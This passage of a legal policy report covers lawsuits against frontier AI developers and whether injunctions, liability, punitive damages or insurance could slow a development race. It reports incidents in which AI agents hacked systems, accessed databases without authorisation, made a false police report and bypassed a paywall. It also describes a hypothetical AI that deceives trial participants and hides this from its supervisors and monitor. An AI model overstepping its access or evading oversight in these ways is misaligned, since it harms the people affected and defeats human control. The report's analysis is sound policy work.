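As an alternative to the second step, the nonprofits could argue that the companies' conduct was "unfair" even if the judge found no nuisance, since the narrow definition in *Cel-Tech* applies only to suits between competitors. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of violating three public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorized access.

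Suing under the UCL also seems to avoid the special-injury rule, but the companies will probably reply that the nonprofits cannot escape the rule by relabeling their claim. California's Civil Code lets a private person sue over a public nuisance that is specially injurious to him, "but not otherwise", and *Cel-Tech* does not allow a UCL claim that another statute actually bars. The nonprofits can cite the 1998 case about selling cigarettes to minors, in which no private person could have enforced the criminal statute directly. But that statute did not expressly rule out private suits, and the Civil Code comes close to doing so, so the companies' objection could end the nuisance part of the case.

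None of the five companies appears to have responded in court. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

### Staff time as lost money

No agent appears to have broken into the nonprofits' own computers, so their best evidence of a loss is probably the staff time they have spent on the problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an association of doctors challenged an insurer's policy of penalizing doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. The California Supreme Court held that this time could count as lost money or property. An organization qualifies if it spends resources, separate from the cost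 of the lawsuit, responding to a threat to its existing mission.

Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, would fit this rule well if it had moved staff from another campaign to advise parents about chatbots. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI, so the companies will argue that it would have spent the same money anyway. The suit can continue as long as one of the four nonprofits qualifies. But the loss must also result from the practice challenged in the suit, and time spent explaining what OpenAI's agents did does not obviously result from anything Meta did.

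The nonprofits have good reason to prefer a state court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group opposing an abortion drug could not "spend its way into standing" in federal court merely by devoting resources to the issue.

### Whether a risk is enough

The UCL allows orders against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the nonprofits do not have to wait for a catastrophe. Courts have also stopped nuisances before anyone was hurt. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical waste dump above an abandoned coal mine. State regulators had approved the dump, but experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape.

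The majority in *Wilsonville* thought a substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but would have accepted a lower probability where the possible harm was severe. The nonprofits need a judge to adopt Ryan's standard, because few experts would call a catastrophe from the next generation of models highly probable.

California precedent is less favorable to such suits. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners sued over jet fuel tanks at a nearby airport. A California appeals court rejected their claims because fear of a future explosion was not enough to establish a private nuisance, and the owners had no special injury to support a public nuisance claim.

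Even under Ryan's approach, the judge would need a rough estimate of how much a freeze would reduce the danger. If a one-year freeze cost the public $20 billion in delayed benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the freeze would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worth its cost. Nobody can measure the chance that precisely, so the result would depend on which experts the judge believed. The freeze would also have to remove the danger rather than postpone it, which it would not do if the companies resumed a year later having learned nothing about controlling their models.

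### What the executives and the incidents prove

The nonprofits rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said. Platkin LLP cites Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and a Google DeepMind paper warning of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

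A court can generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against that company, but these prove less than they seem to. Amodei's figure covers the whole future of AI, whoever builds it, so it does not estimate the danger from Anthropic's next model, which is the danger a court order could prevent. Altman made his remark months before OpenAI existed. Amodei's beliefs are also weak evidence against Meta.

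Anthropic made a more formal statement in a filing for its stock-market listing, warning that a catastrophe might be too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company can be liable to investors for false statements in such a filing, but also for leaving out a risk, so lawyers tend to list everything that could go wrong.

The companies would still find it awkward to disown these statements. To argue that the danger is remote, a company might have to tell a judge that its chief executive had exaggerated, soon after he had asked governments to take his warnings seriously.

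The incidents are better evidence because they have already happened. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Platkin LLP lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall around Georgia's vote counts. California courts issue injunctions over past conduct only if it will probably happen again, and several incidents at two companies within a few months suggest that it will.

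OpenAI could argue that the danger ended when it paused training its most capable models in September. That argument is fairly weak, because OpenAI can resume whenever it decides its safeguards are good enough, and judges are wary of letting a defendant end a case by stopping temporarily.

However, the incidents prove a smaller danger than the one the nonprofits fear. An agent getting past a paywall shows that its developer does not fully control it, but not that the agent could kill anyone. The incidents described at the start of the complaint also all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the nonprofits will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

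A judge who accepted the evidence could order OpenAI and Anthropic to run their agents only in closed test environments that an outside expert had checked. Such an order would address the harm that has actually occurred and leave the companies free to build more capable models.

### An order a judge could enforce

A company that disobeys a court order can be in contempt of court, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. A ban on any model "more capable than the best current model" would be hard to apply. One new model might write better code than the old one but do worse at chemistry. Another might be equally capable but cost a tenth as much to run, letting a criminal run ten times as many copies for the same money. A third might be better at detecting that a user is suicidal. That is arguably a new capability, in which case the ban would keep a safer model off the market.

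The judge could instead list tests and set a maximum score for each, but the tests would soon be out of date, and developers could train models to score just below the limit. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, and SB 53 already uses a computing-power threshold to decide which developers it covers. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

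Judges can also appoint experts to supervise complicated orders, as they have done with prisons and polluters for years at a time. A monitor for five AI companies would need access to their most valuable secrets and a staff who understood the technology as well as the companies' engineers do. Independent monitors could be as hard to find as independent expert witnesses.

### Whether the pace of AI is for legislatures

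AI developers' best precedent may be *Diamond v. General Motors* (1971). A Los Angeles County resident sued nearly 300 companies and public bodies over smog, on behalf of about seven million people, and asked the court to stop the pollution. A California appeals court dismissed the case. It reasoned that the legislature had already set up a system to control air pollution, and that he was asking judges to adopt stricter limits than elected representatives had.

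The AI companies can make much the same argument about SB 53. California's legislature considered catastrophic risks from frontier models and chose to make developers publish safety frameworks rather than limit the models' capabilities. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

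The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place and that no agency licenses AI models as air-quality officials license smokestacks. A judge who stepped in would therefore not be overruling a regulator. This seems right, but it does not address the other part of *Diamond*, about what judges are able to decide. A freeze would affect medical research, jobs and national defense, and the people with the most at stake would not be parties to the case.

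California courts have, however, stopped a major industry's harmful practices before. The Gold Run Ditch and Mining Company washed away hillsides with jets of water and dumped thousands of cubic yards of debris into the American River every day. In 1884 the California Supreme Court upheld an order against the dumping, although mining was lawful and the state's economy had been built on it. That case was easier than a suit to stop AI development would be, because the debris was already in the river, the attorney general had brought the suit, and anyone could see whether the company was obeying the order.

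On the evidence so far, a court therefore seems unlikely to order a complete freeze, even if the nonprofits overcome the objections to their right to sue. An order about containing agents is much more likely.

### Florida and the eight states

State attorneys general do not have to show a special injury or lost money, so Florida and the other eight states avoid some of the biggest problems the nonprofits face.

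Florida describes competition in the most detail. In its complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, the state blames the alleged harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". It repeats the allegations about the rushed launch of GPT-4o and quotes an employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. It also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under control, but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. Much of this comes from press reports, so Florida will need documents or witnesses to prove it.

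In June, Florida asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and orders against misleading safety claims and the collection of young children's data. It did not specifically ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

That request came on 28 September. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists six temporary orders that the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants. One would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval. Another would stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The rest cover children's data, safety claims, pretending to have human attributes, and features that prolong conversations.

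Florida's lawyers again used statements by people at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, they quoted Paul Christiano, a new board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. They also quoted Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that humans could keep them under control. Engadget reports Uthmeier's claim that the defendants had publicly endorsed the order he was seeking. That claim goes too far, because OpenAI's spokesman said that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

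OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. Florida argues that it needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which would be easier than meeting the usual test for temporary relief. OpenAI can answer that Florida's complaint is mainly about what ChatGPT did to users, and that halting training would not make the existing chatbot any safer. Territory is also a problem because, as Tom's Hardware points out, the statute Florida relies on provides for orders effective throughout the state, and OpenAI is based in California.

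Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each filed in its own state court, so eight judges could reach different conclusions (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health.

The other states suing OpenAI say less about rivals than Florida does and more about profit. According to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), prosecutors described "a reckless pursuit of profit". Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that commercial priorities overshadowed essential safety measures. That may be enough for a nuisance claim, since the public suffers equally whether a company neglects safety to beat a competitor or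 to save money.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want a ban on OpenAI building self-improving models until the company can guarantee that such models will act in line with human values. There is no accepted test for that, so OpenAI could not meet the condition for now. The parties would also argue about when self-improvement begins, because developers already use models to write code for later ones.

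Florida's proposed order is easier to check, because OpenAI would either have outside approval or not. But it would leave the hard decisions to the approver, and no established body does this work yet.

| | Nonprofits | Florida | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | five frontier developers | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI |
| Allegation about competition | the companies keep racing to build systems they cannot control | OpenAI cut tests to win an "arms race" | OpenAI put profit before safety |
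| Limit sought on development | nothing more capable than each company's best current model | no models without outside safeguards and approval | no self-improving models unless aligned with human values |
| Status | no ruling appears to be public | request for temporary orders pending on 12 November 2026 | no ruling appears to be public |

OpenAI told reporters after the October suits that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving its safeguards.

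### Whether an order would hand the lead to others

An order against one developer leaves its rivals free to keep cutting their tests. In the earlier example, developers A and B both cut their tests, each received a payoff of 60, and outsiders faced 100 in expected harm. If a court ordered only A to test in full, B would still gain by cutting. The expected harm to outsiders would fall to 50, but A's payoff would drop to 40 and B's would rise to 90. An order that bound both developers would reduce the expected harm to zero and give each a payoff of 70.

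A freeze works differently from an order to test. If A could not release a model at all, B would be first however long it took. B would get 100 by testing in full and 90 by cutting tests, so it would test in full. But if a third developer, C, were also outside the order, B and C would race each other as before.

Suing five companies, as the nonprofits did, therefore makes more sense than seeking an order against OpenAI alone. Even if Florida won an order that applied everywhere, Anthropic, Google and the others would keep racing, and some of OpenAI's customers would move to them. The nonprofits' order would still not bind Chinese developers. Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China.

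The possibility that other developers would continue is a good reason to prefer a broad order, but it is not a complete defense. The Gold Run company was not the only one dumping debris, and the court held that it could restrain those responsible for a nuisance together or separately. A judge deciding on a temporary order would still consider whether it would do any good. If developers outside the order would reach the same capabilities six months later, a freeze would delay those capabilities by six months. The delay could be worthwhile if researchers used it to make agents easier to contain, or legislators used it to write rules for all developers.

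Like a statute, a court order would avoid the antitrust problem, but a settlement would be riskier. If all five companies promised the nonprofits to hold back their next models, the subscribers already suing four of them could argue that the settlement was an agreement to restrict competition.

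## Strict liability, damages and insurance: whether paying for harm would slow a race

Unlike a court order, which takes the decision to release a model away from the developer, damages change only what the release costs. A developer that expects to pay for every injury will still hurry if being first is worth more than the damages.

### When full compensation is too cheap

In the earlier example of a four-week delay, an immediate release carried a 3% chance of a $2 billion accident, or $60 million in expected harm. If negligence law works perfectly, every victim of a hurried release sues and wins, while a developer that waits owes nothing. Hurrying costs the developer $60 million in expected damages. Waiting costs it $65 million, made up of $5 million for the tests and $60 million in profit lost to the rival. The developer therefore hurries, even though a court that ignored the lost profit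 would call this careless.

The $60 million figure is right only if every victim can prove causation. That is plausible here because the tests would have prevented two accidents in three, so they would more likely than not have prevented any given accident.

The rival's choice makes no difference if a developer gains as much from being first as it loses from being second. The table shows each developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with releasing at the same time as its rival and paying for neither tests nor damages.

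| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A −5, B −5 | A −65, B 0 |
| A hurries | A 0, B −65 | A −60, B −60 |

If B waits, A loses 5 by waiting and nothing by hurrying. If B hurries, A loses 65 by waiting and 60 by hurrying. Either way, A is 5 better off hurrying, and so is B. Both therefore hurry and lose 60 each, though they would have lost only 5 each if both had waited. The expected harm to other people rises from $40 million to $120 million, even though the law makes both developers pay for all of it.

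Compensation is too small to deter the developer because courts base it on what the victims lost, not on what the developer can take from its rival. In the example at the start of this report, the prize was smaller than the harm, so liability for less than half of the harm would have been enough. Here the prize equals the harm, and the developer also saves $5 million by skipping the tests.

Real victims also lose some of their suits. Let q be the share of suits that succeed and m the damages as a multiple of the harm. Waiting is cheaper for the developer when

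q × m × $60 million > $65 million

Damages must exceed 1.08 times the harm if every suit succeeds, about 2.2 times if half succeed, and about 4.3 times if a quarter succeed.

Strict liability would not necessarily deter haste better than negligence. A developer that tested first would still pay for the remaining 1% chance of an accident, which is $20 million, so waiting would reduce its expected damages by $40 million instead of the $60 million under negligence. To deter haste equally well, strict liability would have to raise claimants' success rate by half, say from 50% to 75%. It might do so, because claimants would no longer have to prove that the tests were too short. Neither rule would be enough by itself in this example.

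The sums at stake for a real developer may be larger. Thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a four-week delay cost such a company 5% of one month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million. Much of that would be lost profit, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its cloud computing whether it uses it or not. A single $10 million award to a family would hardly affect the decision to delay, since it would take 28 such awards to match the lost revenue.

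### Abnormally dangerous activities

Anyone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI in much the same way.

Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. California courts generally use an older list of six factors, which includes the activity's value to the community.

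Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. The dispute would then be about how much risk remains after reasonable care. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) also argues that the existing category fits, since AI developers admit they do not know what AI can do.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to disagree. They have generally refused to apply this rule to companies that sell dangerous products, such as guns, reasoning that the danger comes from improper use. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

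The objection about sellers is strong when a criminal misuses a model, because a criminal is not taking reasonable care, but it is weaker when a model escapes during testing. If agents can break out of a test environment that competent people built carefully, the danger lies in the activity itself, as it does with blasting. Hugging Face could make this argument about the July 2026 break-in, and OpenAI might have to give the awkward reply that better containment would have worked.

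In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) favors strict liability mainly because he expects courts in negligence cases to check only whether the developer took well-established precautions. A strictly liable developer would have to consider everything that affects the risk, including the basic design of the model.

He adds that strict liability does not require people to agree in advance about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who want to license models must first settle on a level of risk, whereas under strict liability developers pay for the injuries that occur. This is an advantage, but in a race it would let the most optimistic company set the pace. If one developer thinks an accident has a 3% chance and another thinks 0.3%, the second expects to pay a tenth as much in damages and will release first.

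Weil helped design a narrower bill, Rhode Island's SB 358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities without the user having any way of knowing. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human who did the same thing would have committed a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen the conduct. Victims would not have to identify a precaution the developer had missed.

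Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits to outsiders applies more strongly to a general rule of strict liability than to this bill. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though its model had only taught programming. Limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities would help, but courts would then have to decide whether finding flaws in software is dangerous in the same way as attacking a power grid. Ramakrishnan thinks they could decide this only by weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

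Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that developers can often reduce risk without giving up much of the benefit, and that liability mainly pushes them to do so. This is persuasive for four weeks of testing, which only delays the benefits, but less so for programming lessons, which the developer can hardly make safe except by teaching less.

### Charging for near misses

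Compensation cannot deter a company from risking a catastrophe it could never pay for. Weil would therefore award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview about the proposal, calls such disasters "nearly catastrophic".

Suppose an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million.

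A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes that juries would find the risk hard to estimate, but he points out that regulators face the same problem and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

The method works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe. If a dangerous model behaves well until it can do enormous harm, there will be no earlier, smaller harm to sue over. Weil acknowledges this, and also that measures that prevent small accidents might not prevent large ones.

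Weil recognizes that liability has limits specific to races. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a model that injures someone. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. He suggests that slowing a race may also require antitrust exemptions and international agreements.

### Ford's rush project

American courts currently require more than a large danger to award punitive damages. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Malice includes "despicable conduct" by someone who consciously disregards other people's safety. A corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the conduct or approved it.

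The best-known California case about a hurried product is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). In May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway. Another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles per hour, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

The Court of Appeal called the Pinto "a rush project". Engineers usually study a new car before it is styled, but the Pinto's styling came first and limited what the engineers could do. They put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with little room to absorb a crash. Ford's tests showed that the tank could leak in collisions at around 20 miles per hour. According to evidence at the trial, changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford executive testified that senior managers went ahead despite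 knowing about the danger and the cheap remedies.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that amount. The appeal court condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits" and reasoned that, without punitive damages, a manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay compensation than to fix a defect, as in the table above.

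People often connect the verdict with a Ford document that compared the cost of a safety change with the value of 180 lives. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the jury never saw the document, which concerned fuel leaks in cars that roll over.

Ford had to pay punitive damages because its managers knew about the danger, and the rush mainly explains how the danger arose. Ford ran tests and ignored the results, whereas OpenAI allegedly did not allow enough time to test GPT-4o. A company that never tested can say it did not know. But if the families prove that safety staff asked for more time and Altman personally refused, a jury could find that he consciously disregarded a risk. His position would also satisfy the rule about officers.

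OpenAI would have some advantages that Ford lacked. California now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, which it did not in 1981, and has since added the word "despicable" to its definition of malice. OpenAI also says that GPT-4o passed the company's mental health tests. A company that honestly relied on passing results may have been careless about what it tested for, but it would be hard to call that malice.

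In *Grimshaw*, the court also refused punitive damages to Lily Gray's family, because California does not allow relatives to collect them for their own loss in a wrongful death suit. An estate can still claim the punitive damages the victim could have claimed had she lived, so families seeking them need to sue on behalf of the estate as well.

### How large a punitive award can be

The US Constitution limits punitive damages too. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million award to a man whose new car BMW had secretly repainted, reducing its value by $4,000. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

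In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and that when the compensation is substantial, the limit may be an award equal to it. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, but may consider those injuries when deciding how reprehensible the company's conduct was.

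Punitive damages within these limits might be enough to deter haste in the four-week example. If half of the suits succeed, total damages must exceed 2.2 times the harm, which requires punitive damages of about 1.2 times the compensation. But if judges cap punitive damages at the amount of compensation, total damages are twice the harm, the developer expects to pay $60 million, and hurrying still costs slightly less than waiting. Deterrence is harder still because claimants must prove malice to get punitive damages. If only half of the successful claimants prove it, their punitive awards must average about 2.3 times their compensation.

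In *Johnson v. Ford Motor Company* (2005), the California Supreme Court refused to let one claimant collect all the profit that a company had made from a wrongful practice, though it allowed juries to consider how profitable the practice was. A jury following that ruling could consider the $60 million that the developer gained by hurrying, but could not award all of it to one claimant.

Weil's near-miss damages would face much more serious trouble. In his clinical trial example, each participant would receive 200 times her compensation. If courts allowed only nine times, the participants would receive $90 million altogether, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion at which the risk was valued. The award would also charge the developer mainly for endangering people outside the case, which *Philip Morris* makes difficult. SB 53 may not help either, because judges compare punitive awards with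 penalties like its maximum of $1 million per violation, and a low penalty counts against a high award.

Weil accepts that the malice requirement and the constitutional cases are formidable obstacles. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, because punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation does not deter enough. They could not remove the constitutional limit, however, so a legislature would probably do better to charge for the risk through a penalty paid to the state, which falls under different constitutional rules.

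### Catastrophes that no developer could pay for

According to thezvi's report on its share registration, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. That would pay for the $2 billion accident in the example more than 60 times, but would cover about 13% of Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe. Anthropic has also already promised around $450 billion to cloud companies over the next seven to ten years.

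Investors may value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, but victims could not collect that sum. The company's value depends on future sales of its models, and those sales would probably collapse if one of the models caused a catastrophe. Google and Meta are less exposed because they earn most of their revenue from advertising, but Ramakrishnan thinks some disasters would bankrupt even the richest developers.

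If a disaster would bankrupt a company, a larger one would cost it no more. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the safer release and $5 trillion after the more profitable one. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything in either disaster.

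He believes negligence does better, because a developer that takes more care may persuade the jury that it owes nothing. His more detailed example can be used to check this. In it, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can buy one of three levels of safety. The table gives the developer's total expected cost, which is the cost of safety plus the expected damages, in millions of dollars.

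| Safety level | Cost of safety | Chance of disaster | Strict liability, if it could pay everything | Strict liability, with $5 billion in assets | Negligence, if a court accepts this level as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | not reasonable |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 10 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 |

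A developer that could pay for all the harm it caused would choose comprehensive safety, which is also best for society. A developer with $5 billion in assets would choose basic safety under strict liability, at a total cost of 60. A negligence rule that requires at least advanced safety improves the result, because the developer would rather spend 50 on advanced safety and owe nothing than stay at the basic level and face a cost of 60.

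But if courts require comprehensive safety, the developer will not comply, because complying costs 200 and breaking the rule by staying at the basic level still costs only 60. On Ramakrishnan's own numbers, the incentive from negligence liability is strong enough only for the advanced level, although he says it is significant for both higher levels.

He also describes how liability could make a race worse. A developer that has caused a disaster and is awaiting a judgment that will bankrupt it has little left to lose, and it may be able to survive only by earning a great deal of money quickly. Releasing an even riskier model could then be its best chance, so the threat of damages would speed up the race in the months before the verdict.

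### What insurers will cover

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy or investors to set aside enough money. This would involve an insurer that does not share the developer's optimism, and the developer would pay a premium at release instead of a possible judgment years later.

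Insurance would help where a developer might go bankrupt or underestimate its risks, but an accurately priced policy would not remove the reward for releasing first. In the four-week example, under strict liability, an insurer would charge $60 million to cover the untested model and $20 million to cover the tested one. The developer would save $40 million by waiting and still lose $65 million. Insurance would slow that developer only if insurers refused to cover an untested model at any price.

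Some insurers may well refuse cover. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that Anthropic filed its share registration on 26 October 2026. The filing repeatedly warns about gaps in the company's insurance. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a passage that calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says Anthropic may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all. That applies to ordinary claims as well as to a catastrophe that might exceed the whole insurance industry's capacity.

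According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also told investors in the registration that new models might develop so quickly that it would lack the time to evaluate and safeguard them. A future claimant could quote this warning to show that the company knew about the danger. But a general warning would not prove that managers knew about a fault in a particular model, so it would be much weaker evidence of malice than Ford's crash tests were.

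OpenAI had only about $300 million in insurance cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays a report in the *Financial Times*. It was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for future lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer to check whether it is underestimating its risks.

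Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. aicentral's *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. They could not easily absorb the failure of a model that thousands of companies use, because all the companies would claim together. Insurers can predict roughly how many house fires there will be because fires in different cities are mostly independent of each other, but faults in copies of the same model are not independent.

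Several insurers have therefore tried to limit what they cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion, so this figure does not show how many customers have lost cover.

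Specialist policies leave gaps too. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which would rule out most large models. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes that insurance against cyberattacks usually excludes physical injury. A hospital whose computers fail might be covered for its lost data but not for a patient's death.

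A report by AIUC, which sells AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that do not mention it. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) adds that AIUC put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. Some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as attempts to sell new policies, and AIUC does stand to gain from them. Still, its figure for direct damage alone is more than 300 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover.

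A law that made insurance compulsory would have to set an amount. If it required $1 billion of cover, developers could probably comply, but the insurer would have no reason to worry about losses above that amount. If it required $1 trillion, no one could sell the policy and the law would work as a ban, which legislators should understand before they set the requirement that high. Weil might accept a ban on a model that no insurer considers safe.

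Compulsory insurance would be difficult to combine with Weil's near-miss damages in California, where insurers may not pay a customer's punitive damages and so have no reason to charge for the risk of them. Legislators would need to change that rule or replace the damages with a charge that insurance can cover.

Weil opposes using the approach of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for AI. The Act required nuclear operators to carry insurance but limited what they could owe, in effect leaving the public to bear the rest. He thinks this makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims, since the limit removes the operator's reason to prevent the worst accidents. He also argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

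### Whether liability discourages looking for danger

Ford's crash tests helped Grimshaw win punitive damages, so the threat of such damages gives companies another reason not to look for faults. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect of tort law, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and the public depends on them to discover the dangers.

He thinks strict liability would be worse than negligence in one respect. If victims no longer have to prove carelessness, a company that produces evidence that its model causes harm stands to pay more because of that evidence. Under negligence, careful testing can at least help the company's defense, so its lawyers can tell executives that following good practice may save them from a ruinous judgment. This gives the lawyers some influence over the launch. They could not make that argument under strict liability.

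Weil's essay, written before Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, contains part of an answer to it. A strictly liable developer pays for harm whether or not it knew about the danger, so it has a reason to find and remove faults before anyone gets hurt. It also has a reason to invent better safety methods, because using the standard ones would not excuse it. Under negligence, a developer may stop once it has taken the same precautions as everyone else.

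Strict liability gives a developer reason to do some safety research and avoid other research. Private tests that lead to a cheap repair will usually save the developer money. But if research revealed a danger with no known remedy, the developer would have to give up the launch or release the model with written proof that it knew. A developer in a race is likely to avoid research that might reveal such a danger, under either strict liability or negligence.

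Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose additional damages on a developer that:

- failed to investigate or disclose the harm it had caused
- did not employ independent experts to look for such risks
- caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used.

He would also consider making directors and officers personally liable for some catastrophes. This might work better than threatening the company, since a person can still fear bankruptcy when the company is already facing it. The last item on the list is particularly relevant to a race because it would hold developers to the standard set by one careful competitor, whereas industry custom can fall to the level of the least careful.

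Even so, Ramakrishnan doubts these changes would be enough. He wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check a developer's work before harm occurs. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. Both agree that compensation alone cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

### The European directive

The European Union has adopted a form of strict liability that covers AI. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

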